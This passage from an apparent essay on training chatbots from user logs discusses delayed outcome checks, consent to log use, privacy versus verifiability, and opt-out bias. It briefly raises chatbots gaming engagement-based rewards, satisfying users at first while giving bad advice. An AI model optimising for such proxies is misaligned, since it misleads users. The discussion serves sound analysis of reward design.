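Outcomes further from the conversation are harder to manipulate. Cursor's check on whether an edit stays in the code is one example, although bad code can stay in if nobody reviews it. For other kinds of work, a developer could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the answer turned out to be right. This takes longer than counting clicks, and many people won't reply, but it can identify users who were satisfied at first but got bad advice.

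### Consent to the use of logs

A user who writes "that's wrong" knows she is giving feedback, at least to the chatbot. A user who closes the window probably doesn't think she is telling anyone anything, but if a chatbot is trained with a reward based on conversation length, her leaving becomes training data too. Permission to store a conversation doesn't obviously cover training on it, publishing it, or using the point at which she left to draw conclusions about her.

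The studies obtained their data on different terms. WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in return for their logs, which is at least an explicit exchange. Chai published anonymised conversations from its experiments. Removing names doesn't establish that people agreed to publication, and personal details in a chat with a companion chatbot may still identify someone. Cursor's two posts explain its rewards in detail, but not what its users agreed to.

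Stronger privacy can make the results harder to check. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the sessions behind their figures and had to rely on Claude's classifications, which they validated against internal data where possible.

Consent also affects whose preferences the data contain. People who trade their logs for free access may want different things from people who pay for privacy. If every law firm opts out, the log will contain no lawyers' corrections. Reweighting the remaining data can't replace them, just as it couldn't for the garden gates where the supervisor never took over.
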